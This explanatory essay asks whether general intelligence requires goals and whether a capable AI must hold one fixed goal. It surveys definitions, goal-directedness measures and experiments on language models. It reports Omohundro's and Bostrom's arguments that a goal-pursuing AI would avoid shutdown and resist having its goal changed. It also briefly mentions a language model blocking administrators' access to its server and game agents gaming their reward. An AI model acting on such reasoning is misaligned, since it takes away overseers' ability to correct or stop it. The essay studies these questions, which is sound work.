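# Does general intelligence require goals, and must the goal be fixed?

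## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether a machine can be generally intelligent without goals. General intelligence is the ability to solve problems across many domains, including problems the system was not built or trained to solve. A goal is a result that a system chooses its actions to achieve. It can be a state of the world, a finished task or an answer to a question. Some researchers hold that general reasoning works only when it aims at outcomes, so any capable AI will have goals. Others accept much of this but deny that the system needs one lasting goal, because the same reasoning could serve whatever goal someone supplies.

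Suppose a user asks an AI to prove a theorem on Monday and to plan a delivery route on Tuesday. Both tasks take many steps, and the system has to abandon a lemma if it finds a counterexample, or change the route if a road is closed. Perhaps it needs only a goal for each step, such as finding a counterexample to a particular lemma. Perhaps it needs a goal for each task, but carries no goal over from Monday to Tuesday. Or perhaps the proof and the route are only means to a single goal, such as pleasing the user.

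Existing systems do both kinds of job. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a coding agent that has helped mathematicians solve problems posed by Paul Erdős and has shortened routes for the company FM Logistic. *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) explains the routing work. The company gave the agent its existing algorithm and a scoring function based on 60 warehouse tours. The function favoured a short average distance per item collected and penalised errors such as overloading a forklift or assigning the same box twice. AlphaEvolve wrote variations of the algorithm, scored them and kept improving on the best. The winning program was 10.4% more efficient than the old one.

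The goal in that case plainly came from outside. But AlphaEvolve is a search procedure that uses a language model, and knowing who wrote the score does not tell us what the model aims at, if anything. The question is harder for a general model that takes its tasks in words. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed.

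### Three claims

The debate tends to run three claims together:

- **Claim A:** every step of general reasoning aims at some outcome.
- **Claim B:** the same reasoning ability can serve any of many goals.
- **Claim C:** a capable system has one fixed goal, which it pursues in every context and which nothing inside it revises.

Claim A matters because, if it is true, nobody can build a powerful AI that has no goals. Claim B matters because it would let people choose what a capable system works on, though if a hospital can redirect a system, a criminal may be able to as well. Claim C matters because most arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous by default depend on it or on a similar claim.

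Those arguments owe much to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises it, a system that pursues a goal efficiently will try to improve itself, protect the goal from change, gather resources and avoid shutdown, whatever the goal is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the reasoning more fully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He starts from an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. The agent can do more for that goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. It will also do more for its present goal if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to resist having the goal changed. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goal so that trading partners can trust it.

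The argument also works for a temporary goal, which gives a system reason to stay switched on for as long as the goal lasts. A theorem prover whose only goal lapses on Monday evening may well have a reason to avoid interruption on Monday afternoon, but the argument gives it no reason to be running on Tuesday. So it matters how long a goal lasts, as well as whether the system has one. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist asks why anyone should assume that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have permanent goals.

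A does not imply C. Every step can aim at some outcome without there being one outcome at which every step aims, just as every letter in a postbag can have an address without all of them going to the same house. Inferring C from A takes a further argument, for example about training or consistency. B is compatible with C, since an assistant whose one fixed goal was to do whatever its user last asked could prove theorems and plan routes equally well.

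### Policies, rewards and utilities

A *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that determines what a system does in each situation. A van driver's policy might include turning left when the next street is closed. A chatbot's policy takes the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Having a policy doesn't imply that a system wants anything, since even a thermostat has one.

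A *reward* is a number that rates how good the current situation is. A *training objective* is the score a learning process uses to adjust a system. Most modern policies are neural networks, which contain a very large number of adjustable values, and training nudges those values to improve the score. In *reinforcement learning*, the score is the reward the policy collects as it acts. Training eventually stops, and the policy usually keeps working without the score.

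A *utility function* gives a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. It lets a system compare gambles. Suppose a route planner loses one point per kilometre and 50 points for a late parcel. An 80-kilometre route with a 10% chance of one late parcel has an expected utility of −80 − 0.1 × 50 = −85. A 90-kilometre route with no such risk has an expected utility of −90, so a planner that maximises expected utility takes the shorter route.

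A system pursues a *terminal* goal for its own sake and an *instrumental* goal because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom calls terminal goals "final". If delivering the parcels is a terminal goal, then buying fuel is instrumental, and the planner should stop buying fuel once it has an electric van.

A training objective is part of how a system was made, while a goal is what the finished system pursues. Evolution is the usual example of how the two can differ. Natural selection in effect scored our ancestors by how many descendants they left, but people want food, sex, company and respect, and many use contraception. Those desires led to descendants reliably enough in the conditions where they evolved, and selection could act only on behaviour, so any motive that produced the right behaviour would pass. Similarly, several internal arrangements of a network can earn the same training score.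 The analogy is loose, because evolution changes genes that then build a brain, while training changes the network directly. It also doesn't show how often a system's goal differs from its training objective.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the reward function seems to determine the final goal of a system that learns by reinforcement, provided that "goal" means only a certain pattern in behaviour. Dung points to game-playing systems that learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as its designers intended. These cases show that behaviour can follow the score when the score differs from what the designers wanted. They are weaker evidence about what the same system would pursue in situations where its behaviour had never been scored.

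### Two definitions of intelligence

The best-known formal definition of intelligence includes goals. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses experts' well-known informal definitions of human intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expresses that phrase mathematically.

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent sends back an action, and so on. The agent is simply a policy, which they write as π: given the whole history so far, it yields a probability for each next action. Each environment μ is a computable rule for producing observations and rewards, with the total reward capped at 1. The value V is the total reward that the policy can expect to earn in that environment. The universal intelligence of the policy is then

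$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where E is the set of all such environments and K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. One with a 10-bit description counts for 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description for about a millionth, so simple environments dominate the sum. Nobody can compute the result exactly, because no program can compute K in general. It still ranks some agents sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it can do nothing but play chess, and a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off beats it.

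In Legg and Hutter's formula, the reward defines the agent's goal. They considered building a goal into each agent, but that would limit the agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in words would require the agent to know a language. A reward signal avoids both problems. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. If the rule changes to reward wrong guesses instead, the coins behave as before, but this counts as a new environment with its own term in the sum. The formula thus scores one policy across a vast number of goals, and a very high score requires something close to claim B.

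The formula does not settle claim C. Legg and Hutter observe that their agent's goal is fixed in a narrow sense, since it always seeks reward, but flexible in a broad sense, since reward can depend on anything. They compare it to an animal that wants treats and will learn whatever trick earns them. But Υ depends only on what the policy does, not on how it works inside. A policy that pursues only reward and a policy that pursues each task for its own sake could earn identical scores.

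They also concede that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but reply that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. This is a good reason to include goals in a measurement, but a much weaker reason to think that the ability itself depends on having them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the weighting's appeal to simplicity.

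The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence without mentioning goals. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its amount of practice and how much generalisation the tasks demand. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks that neither could have known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence on this view, because a developer can produce it with unlimited data or built-in knowledge.

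Chollet's formalisation of the idea reintroduces goals. Every task has a scoring function, and the system's job is to produce programs that will score well. Chollet writes that the formalism implicitly assumes this "goal" and does not model why the system should pursue it. So the definition omits the motive but does not show that a system could do without one.

Chollet also reports a result that bears on claim B. People are good at finding the shortest tour through a small set of points, an easier version of Tuesday's delivery problem. When asked for the *longest* tour, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb, which is to go to the farthest point at each step. Whatever method people use for the shortest tour does not fully carry over when the goal is reversed, so an ability can be general and still work much better for some goals than for others.

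Chollet's research programme has since moved towards goals. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a set of small puzzle games that counts "goal-setting" among the components of what it calls agentic intelligence. Nobody tells the player the objective, so the player has to work it out. The best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for that model in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. This is strong evidence that a system can discover a goal it was not given. But the designers chose each game's winning condition and the score rewards finding it, so a player could score perfectly without carrying any lasting goal of its own from one game to the next.

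Definitions like these can classify the same system differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper checks this claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim holds under definitions based on performance but not under some others, including those based on skill acquisition.

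The same thing would happen with goals. If we define intelligence as requiring them, everything we call intelligent will have them. That wouldn't stop someone from building a machine that proves theorems and plans routes without goals; we would just need another word for it. Even if the definition doesn't mention goals, they may still turn out to be necessary for doing these things.

### The orthogonality thesis

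Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, so a brilliant system could devote itself to counting grains of sand. He grants some minor limits. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent one that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it does not predict which goals a real AI will have. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) therefore concludes from it only that making a system very capable does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or anything else in particular.

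Orthogonality is a thesis about which agents are possible. People sometimes treat it as claim B, and Bostrom does say that intelligent search can serve any goal, but the thesis could be true even if there were a separate possible machine for every goal and no machine could ever switch. Monday's theorem and Tuesday's route require a single system that can take up either. Orthogonality does not establish C either, because even if an agent's final goal could be almost anything, it would not follow that the agent must have one or must keep it.

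One exchange over the thesis shows that gap. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a superintelligence, being better than humans at reasoning generally, should be able to reconsider whether its goals are sensible. Dung answers that it may be able to but have no motive to do so, because changing its goal would usually be a loss when judged by its current goal. This answer works if the system already has a settled final goal by which it judges every change. It is much weaker against someone who doubts that a capable system needs such a goal.

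*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a different objection, from biology. It calls the separation of intelligence from values unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may be true of organisms without refuting a thesis about what is possible in principle. But it raises a question about machines that Dung leaves open, which is whether many different reward functions could each train a system to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks, or only some could. If only some could, general ability would constrain goals, at least in systems that training can produce.

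## How to tell whether a system is directed at a goal

Testing whether every step of general reasoning aims at an outcome requires a way to recognise aiming. Finding something that a system maximises doesn't show that the system is aiming at it, because every system maximises something.

The proof is short. Take any policy. Let h be the history so far, meaning everything the system has observed and done, and let a be an action. Then define a utility function that gives a point for each action the policy would take anyway:

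$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A robot that twitches at every one of 100 steps scores 100 on U. If it had reached for a cup at one step instead, it would have scored 99. The robot therefore maximises U perfectly, and so does a rock, if we count lying still as an action.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), noting that others had given it before. Shah was arguing against the claim that a very intelligent AI must choose consistently, therefore maximise expected utility, and therefore pursue goals. The last step fails if twitching also counts as maximising utility. The function U can't help us predict what the robot will do, because we have to know that before we can write U down. By contrast, "It wants to deliver the parcels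 cheaply" fits in one sentence and lets us predict a detour when a road closes. Shah accepts that a system built to maximise an explicitly written utility function would usually be goal-directed, since any function that people can write down must be fairly simple.

Shah also describes a machine that predicts the world accurately and could work out how to change it, but uses neither ability to choose its actions. Shah thinks such a machine could count as intelligent, though nobody would build one. Like the agent with no objective that Legg and Hutter considered, it would never show its intelligence in anything it did.

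### Changing the rules and spoiling the prize

Researchers usually use a narrower definition, which excludes the twitching robot. They call a system goal-directed if it chooses actions based on their likely results, so its actions change when the obstacles or the desired result change.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has a goal if treating it as having one is a good way to predict what it will do. His book *The Intentional Stance* (1987) distinguishes three ways to predict a thing's behavior: applying the laws of physics to it, asking what its parts are designed to do, or assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Dennett calls the third the intentional stance. Few people could predict a chess program's next move from its circuits, but anyone who plays well can assume that it is trying to win and look for a strong move. We could also say that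 a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but we gain little by it, because the thermostat's design is just as easy to describe and also lets us predict what will happen when the sensor sticks.

Predicting a system's behavior tests whether it is directed at a goal only in situations that differ from those already observed. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses minimax, a method that follows every possible continuation to the end of the game, assumes the opponent will reply as well as possible, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. The two play identically under the normal rules. If the rule is reversed so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly because it takes the rules as an input, but the other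 program loses because its table still tells it to complete rows.

A reader of Shah's post suggested that making the table must have involved a goal. That seems right, since somebody had to work out the moves. But the maker had that goal, and the finished program need not have it. Similarly, FM Logistic's scoring function helped to select the routing program but need not be a goal of that program.

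Reversing the rule tests both whether a program is directed at a goal and whether it can take up a different one, which is the subject of claim B. Imagine a third program that searches ahead just as carefully but always tries to make three in a row, whatever the rules. It would lose the reversed game too, even though it is directed at a goal, because it can't change that goal. To tell it apart from the table, we could keep the goal the same and change the obstacles, for example by blocking a square. The program would look for another row, while the table would have no entry for the new board.

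Psychologists have a related test for animals, called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats them. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it delivers nothing, because otherwise even a habitual presser could learn that the lever now leads to something unpleasant. A rat that was pressing to get pellets should press less from the start, while one that was pressing out of habit should press about as much as before.

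*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) lists a test of this kind among the ways to measure goal-directedness in people. Reinforcement learning has a similar distinction between model-based learners, which use an internal model of their surroundings to anticipate where a sequence of actions will lead, and model-free learners, which do not (*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, 2014). People do both. Someone who plans a holiday carefully may still drive towards the old office on the first morning of a new job. So it may be a mistake to ask whether a whole system is goal-directed, when some of its choices are and others are not.

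Each of these tests uses only behavioural evidence. On a mechanistic account, the system must also contain some representation of the result that helps to select its actions. Minimax qualifies because the program contains a rule for recognising a win and the search uses it, whereas the table contains only moves and so does not qualify. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores and stabilises one.

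Finding a search inside a system isn't enough to show that the system is directed at a goal. Shah gives the example of a program that searches its possible actions for one beginning with the letter "A". Shah also thinks such a search isn't necessary, since many people are goal-directed even though their brains have no built-in goal for choosing actions.

### A measure based on prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse can tell whether a piece of cheese is to its left or right, and moves one way or the other. The measure quantifies how strongly the mouse's behaviour suggests that it is after the cheese.

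The calculation starts from a proposed utility function U, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A perfect maximiser would get the cheese every time, but a mouse may want cheese and still make mistakes. So the method uses a range of "soft" maximisers, which choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(βU). If β is zero, every option is equally likely. The larger β is, the more reliably the maximiser gets the cheese. For any given success rate, this formula describes the most random behaviour that achieves that rate, so using it requires the fewest assumptions about the mouse beyond the goal and how well the mouse pursues it.

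The measure is how much better the best-fitting soft maximiser predicts the actual choices than chance does:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\log \pi_\beta(d_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the policy under test and π_β is the soft maximiser. At step t, the system is in situation s, has n options and makes choice d. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over what the policy under test does.

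Suppose that the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. The best-fitting soft maximiser also does so 90% of the time (β is then about 1.1). The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.325. For a coin toss, the average is ln ½, or about −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). A mouse that goes to the cheese half the time scores 0, and one that always does scores about 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. More choices allow a higher score because they provide more evidence.

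A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent avoidance is no more likely to be accidental than consistent pursuit, but they note that the score for avoidance could be made negative.

The measure avoids the triviality problem only if the tester chooses the right outcomes. If a system's own actions count as outcomes, every policy that involves no chance gets the maximum score, including the twitching robot's. If the only outcome is whether some coffee arrives, the robot should score close to zero, because almost any other behaviour would also fail to deliver it. A language model's actions are the text it writes, so MacDermott and colleagues think it would be uninformative to measure the model against that text. The tester has to choose something that the text might bring about, such as a correct proof or a working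 route.

Another solution is to penalise complicated utility functions. Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg did this in 2018 when they estimated whether a moving object was an "agent" with a goal or merely a "device". Their method classified running in circles as device-like and heading straight for a particular zone as agent-like.

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where the system had to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. They made a good policy worse by replacing more and more of its moves with random ones. Its score for the intended goal was 2.4 with 10% random moves and 0.2 with 50%. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target. The best policy's score fell from 37.8 with a one-square target to 16.8 with three squares, because success on an easier task is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing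 the goal. But when they searched for the goal that best fitted the policy's behaviour, the score stayed above 30. The policy always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the intended one.

They also proved a theorem that applies to Monday's proof. If the system can please the user only through the proof it produces, its behaviour must appear at least as directed at the proof as at the user's pleasure. A high score for the proof therefore can't show whether the proof is the system's terminal goal or only a means to a further one.

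### Tests on language models

A system may fail at a task because it is not directed at the goal or because it isn't able to reach it. Everitt and colleagues tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a system uses the abilities it has for the goal it has been given:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual score}-\text{score from random choices}}{\text{score with full use of its abilities}-\text{score from random choices}}$$

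For instance, suppose a model is told to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model actually reaches 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm it could have added to the random average. A less capable model can still score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

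The experiments used a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of about a tenth of the height. One task was to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Another was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while the simulation replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined measuring, planning and building.

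To estimate each model's capability, the researchers tested the component skills separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block. They then simulated how well a system with exactly those skills would do on the whole task. The study covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

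Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. This was clearest when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was the first stage of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score, and the remaining gap may have been due to chance. The models' ranking was similar across tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still did not fully use its abilities.

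Long conversations can degrade a model's performance, so the researchers also tested for that. They led the Gemini models through the same subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they had to organise the work themselves.

This is good evidence that a model can be capable without being strongly goal-directed, at least for those models, which are now several generations old. It is less clear what the models were doing instead of pursuing the goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that training may have taught them to be brief or to finish quickly, so a low score might reflect a competing goal. The measurements would also make sense if the models pursued a small, immediate goal more fully than the larger goal it was part of. That would be consistent with Claim A, but it would be evidence against the idea that a single overall goal organises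 all the steps.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, to reach a target square on a grid. The model could see the whole map as text. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares on a side and from open to maze-like. The researchers compared each move with the best possible one.

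The model made fewer optimal moves on harder grids. On the smallest grids 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest. Every move was optimal in open grids, but only two-thirds were in mazes. The researchers found no significant difference in performance when they rotated or mirrored the map, or swapped the start and the target. A system that had only memorised moves for familiar layouts would be unlikely to perform as consistently.

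Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in every run. After they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. This is close to an outcome devaluation test. The model left the key alone in most runs, but picking it up in the others resembles a habit. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys in games usually matter.

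The researchers examined what the model represented internally by training a small network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the target within two squares of its true position. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the grid the probe recovered. So the model may often have been moving sensibly towards a target that it had slightly misplaced. Some of these matches will be luck, since on a fairly open grid two of the four possible moves often lead towards the target.

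The researchers also found traces of a plan. Just after the model reasoned about its move, another probe predicted its next action correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model reasoned, the same kind of probe predicted all of the first five actions correctly 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activations directly, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The model's behaviour is good evidence that it was directed at the target, but the internal evidence doesn't yet show which representation was responsible.

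### Is there an objective answer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They believe a measurement only describes how well a system fits the model someone has chosen to apply to it.

Their main complaint is about how precisely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, a particular kind, or any cheese at all, and it might want to eat now or to claim the cheese and eat later. We can always add another condition to a goal, and the same behaviour will often fit both versions. They also describe a maze with no cheese in it, where a mouse searching for cheese looks just like one wandering at random. If there are two mice, each may act on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

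Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that examining a system's internals can show whether it has a goal. Two systems might pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and a mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese. Xu and Rivera had tried to detect goal-directedness from networks' internal states in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained other networks to identify from the raw weights which task each had learned. These other networks did no better than chance.

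Defenders of measurement have good replies to many of these objections. Testing a mouse in an empty maze is bad experimental design, which adding cheese would fix. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may mean only a lack of evidence. Experiments can also often settle what kind of cheese the mouse is after, for example by offering it mozzarella. If no possible experiment could distinguish two descriptions of a goal, the difference between them would not matter for predicting the system's behavior. We also don't usually need the most precise description. Rajcic and Søgaard give an example from AI safety of a language model that tries to block administrators' access to the server it runs on. Its operators would want to know about this behavior well before they had determined its exact goal.

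The experiment with 1,000 networks is weak evidence about goals. The networks only sorted points into two groups, which need not involve a goal. The failure to read a task from raw weights also leaves open whether someone could read a goal from a system's activity while it pursues one.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that every score depends on the choice of outcomes, situations and candidate goals. But once those are chosen, anyone who calculates the score for the 90% mouse will get 0.37. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

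The choice of situations matters most for claim C. Arghal and colleagues note that behavioural experiments could in principle identify a system's goal if the system pursued it perfectly everywhere and the experimenter could design any environment, but they doubt that language models meet these conditions. Testers can support claim A for a particular task by changing the task and checking whether the system's steps change with it. Claim C covers every context, and testers can try only some, so they also need a reason to expect the same goal in the rest.

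## The argument that every step of reasoning aims at an outcome

A van with 20 deliveries can make them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. A computer that checked a billion orders a second would need 77 years to get through them all, and Tuesday's planner has only until the van leaves. Monday's prover is worse off, because proofs can be of any length and the list of things to try never ends. Both have to ignore nearly every thought they could have, so something must determine which few they do have. The argument for claim A starts from there:

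1. A reasoner could think far more thoughts than it has time for.
2. On a new problem, no stored routine says which thoughts to think.
3. So the reasoner must select thoughts by how much it expects them to contribute to some result.
4. Selecting steps by their expected results is goal-directedness.

If these claims are true, every step of general reasoning aims at some outcome. The last line only repeats the definition of goal-directedness, and it is hard to deny that any finite machine working on a problem of realistic size is short of time. The most doubtful part is the "must" in the third line, since a reasoner might instead narrow the options by following a rule or a habit.

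### Choosing what to think about

The central idea appears in *Consequentialist cognition*, a page on Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment. The page calls a system "consequentialist" if it is goal-directed because it forecasts what its actions will lead to. This meaning is separate from the ethical theory of the same name. A chess program that searches ahead makes such forecasts within chess, while people make them across domains. For example, a person might choose a chess move in order to win a game and then a tournament, and use the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk.

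Arbital then suggests that it may be impossible to remove this kind of reasoning and keep an AI useful, because a sufficiently advanced AI may have to choose "what thoughts to think about" by their consequences. The page offers this as a "maybe" and does not try to prove it. If this is true, it applies even to a system that only answers questions, since that system still has to choose how to spend its time before it answers.

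Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, gives a fuller argument in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). If we lock some mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they will come out knowing more mathematics, although no new data reached them. Byrnes attributes this to a cycle in which people generate ideas, select the good ones and build on those. They can select by looking at new evidence or by using what he calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. Natural selection works without discernment only because it runs an extraordinary number of trials. A scientist can run far fewer, and needs discernment even to decide which experiment is worth running.

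Byrnes describes a mechanism for this in *The technical alignment problem*, part of a series on brain-like AI. One part of the system proposes a thought, and another part, a learned value function, estimates how much reward the thought will eventually lead to. The system follows up the thought if the estimate is high, and drops it and tries another if the estimate is low. Byrnes also thinks it is hard to get things done without wanting them done.

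In January 2025 Byrnes thought that publicly available AI models did not yet have the whole cycle to any significant degree. Models have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Some machines can therefore now generate and select ideas well enough to make discoveries, but we can't tell from the proofs how they select them.

The selecting could also happen outside the reasoner. Hong, in *Discovery Without and With a Self*, reports an argument like Byrnes's from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who holds that discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention. Hong's own system proposes many plans, and the environment evaluates them by whether they work. AlphaEvolve's scoring function evaluated the proposals for the warehouse routes. In such a set-up the whole process selects by results, but perhaps no individual proposal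 aims at anything. However, the shortage of time applies to proposals too. A generator that wrote random text would never have produced a working routing program, so a great deal of selecting must have happened before AlphaEvolve's proposals were scored.

### What a thought is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the idea an exact form in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated each possible computation as an action with a cost, usually time, and asked how much it would improve the reasoner's eventual choice. The value of a computation c is

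$$\mathrm{VOC}(c)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a U_c(a)\right]-\max_a U(a)-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

Here U(a) is the expected worth of option a given what the reasoner knows now, and U_c(a) is its expected worth once the reasoner has seen the computation's result. 𝔼 averages over the computation's possible results. An ideal reasoner does the most valuable computation available, then the next, and acts as soon as no further computation is worth the resources it uses.

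Suppose that Tuesday's planner can send the van by the ring road or through town, and that the goal is to arrive early. The ring road has a value of 0.6. The town route has a value of 0.9 if the bridge is open, which has a probability of 1/4, and 0.3 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45, so a planner that had to choose at once would take the ring road.

Suppose that the planner can work out from the tide tables whether the bridge will be open, but doing so reduces the value of the outcome by 0.02. A quarter of the time it learns that the bridge is open and switches to the town route, which is worth 0.9. Otherwise it stays with the ring road, which is worth 0.6. The average is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.675, which is 0.075 more than choosing at once. Subtracting the 0.02 leaves a net gain of 0.055, so the planner should do the computation.

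Suppose instead that the van is carrying glassware and the goal is a smooth ride. The town route is worth 0.5 whether or not the bridge is open, and the ring road is worth 0.9 if the council has resurfaced it and 0.3 if it hasn't, with equal probability. Studying the tides can't change the choice, so it is worth −0.02. Searching the council's records for roadworks also subtracts 0.02, but it raises the expected worth of the choice from 0.6 to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the search is worth 0.08. When the goal was to arrive early, the same search would have been worth −0.02. The roads are the same in both cases, so the difference in which computation is worth doing comes from the goal.

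This is the best support for the step from scarce time to goal-directed thinking, but it applies only to a reasoner that already has a goal, because the formula takes the worth of each option as given. A reasoner without a goal might still be able to think, but the formula would provide no basis for ranking its thoughts or judging its thinking good or bad.

Nobody can apply the formula literally at every step, either. Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation that takes time, and asking whether that estimate is worth making starts a regress. Russell and Wefald therefore used quick approximations, such as valuing each computation as if the reasoner would act immediately after it. Any reasoner that avoids the regress must select some thoughts without first thinking about what they will achieve. So "expects" in the argument has to cover estimates that the reasoner doesn't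 calculate, such as a learned sense that a line of attack looks promising.

### Programs that set themselves subgoals

Some of the earliest AI programs chose their steps the way the argument describes. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began building the General Problem Solver in the late 1950s. A user gave the program a starting point, a target, a set of operations, and a table showing which operations reduce which kinds of difference. The program compared the current state with the target, picked a difference and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If the program couldn't yet apply that operation, it made applying the operation a subgoal and repeated the procedure.

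Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the present situation and the desired one is distance, and a car reduces distance. But the car won't start without a new battery, so getting a battery becomes a subgoal. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent can get one by phoning the shop. The phone call makes sense only as a way to get the battery, which the parent needs only to drive the child to school. Arbital calls this backward chaining, because it starts from the desired outcome and works back to something the reasoner can do now.

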